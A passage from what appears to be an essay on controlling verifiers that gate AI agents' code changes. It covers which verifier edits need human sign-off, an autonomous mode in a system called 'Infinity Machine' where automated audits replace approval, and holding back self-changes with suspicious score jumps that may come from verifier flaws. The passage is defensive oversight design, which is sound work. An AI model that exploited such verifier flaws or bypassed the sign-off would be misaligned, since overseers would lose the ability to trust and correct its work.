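| Changing who can edit the verifier, or what counts as tightening | Yes | The other protections depend on these rules |
| Raising the threshold, or adding a veto that ordinary code can check | Not always | The new version can't admit anything new, but may reject good changes |

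For the last row, the company should set a limit on false rejects, exempt rollbacks and urgent repairs, and have a person regularly review the accumulated restrictions. Without that review, people may not notice if the gate stops admitting useful work.

*Infinity Machine* describes a less cautious alternative. A person must normally approve a new evaluator before it takes effect, but in the system's autonomous mode three checks can replace that approval: a test on known cases, an audit that tries to defeat the evaluator, and an independent recheck of the final result. These checks are useful even when a person signs off, and that person should see the results. The system also holds back any change to itself that brings an unusually large gain in score, which is sensible because the gain may come from a flaw in the verifier.

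Sign-off is more practical for changes to the verifier than for ordinary changes, because a company may revise its verifier a dozen times while its agents submit 10,000 changes. An approver can spend a day comparing each revision with the old version. The approver also needs to understand the work the verifier checks. For example, only someone who understands the payment service is likely to notice a flaw like the one in the shop's exception for idempotency keys.
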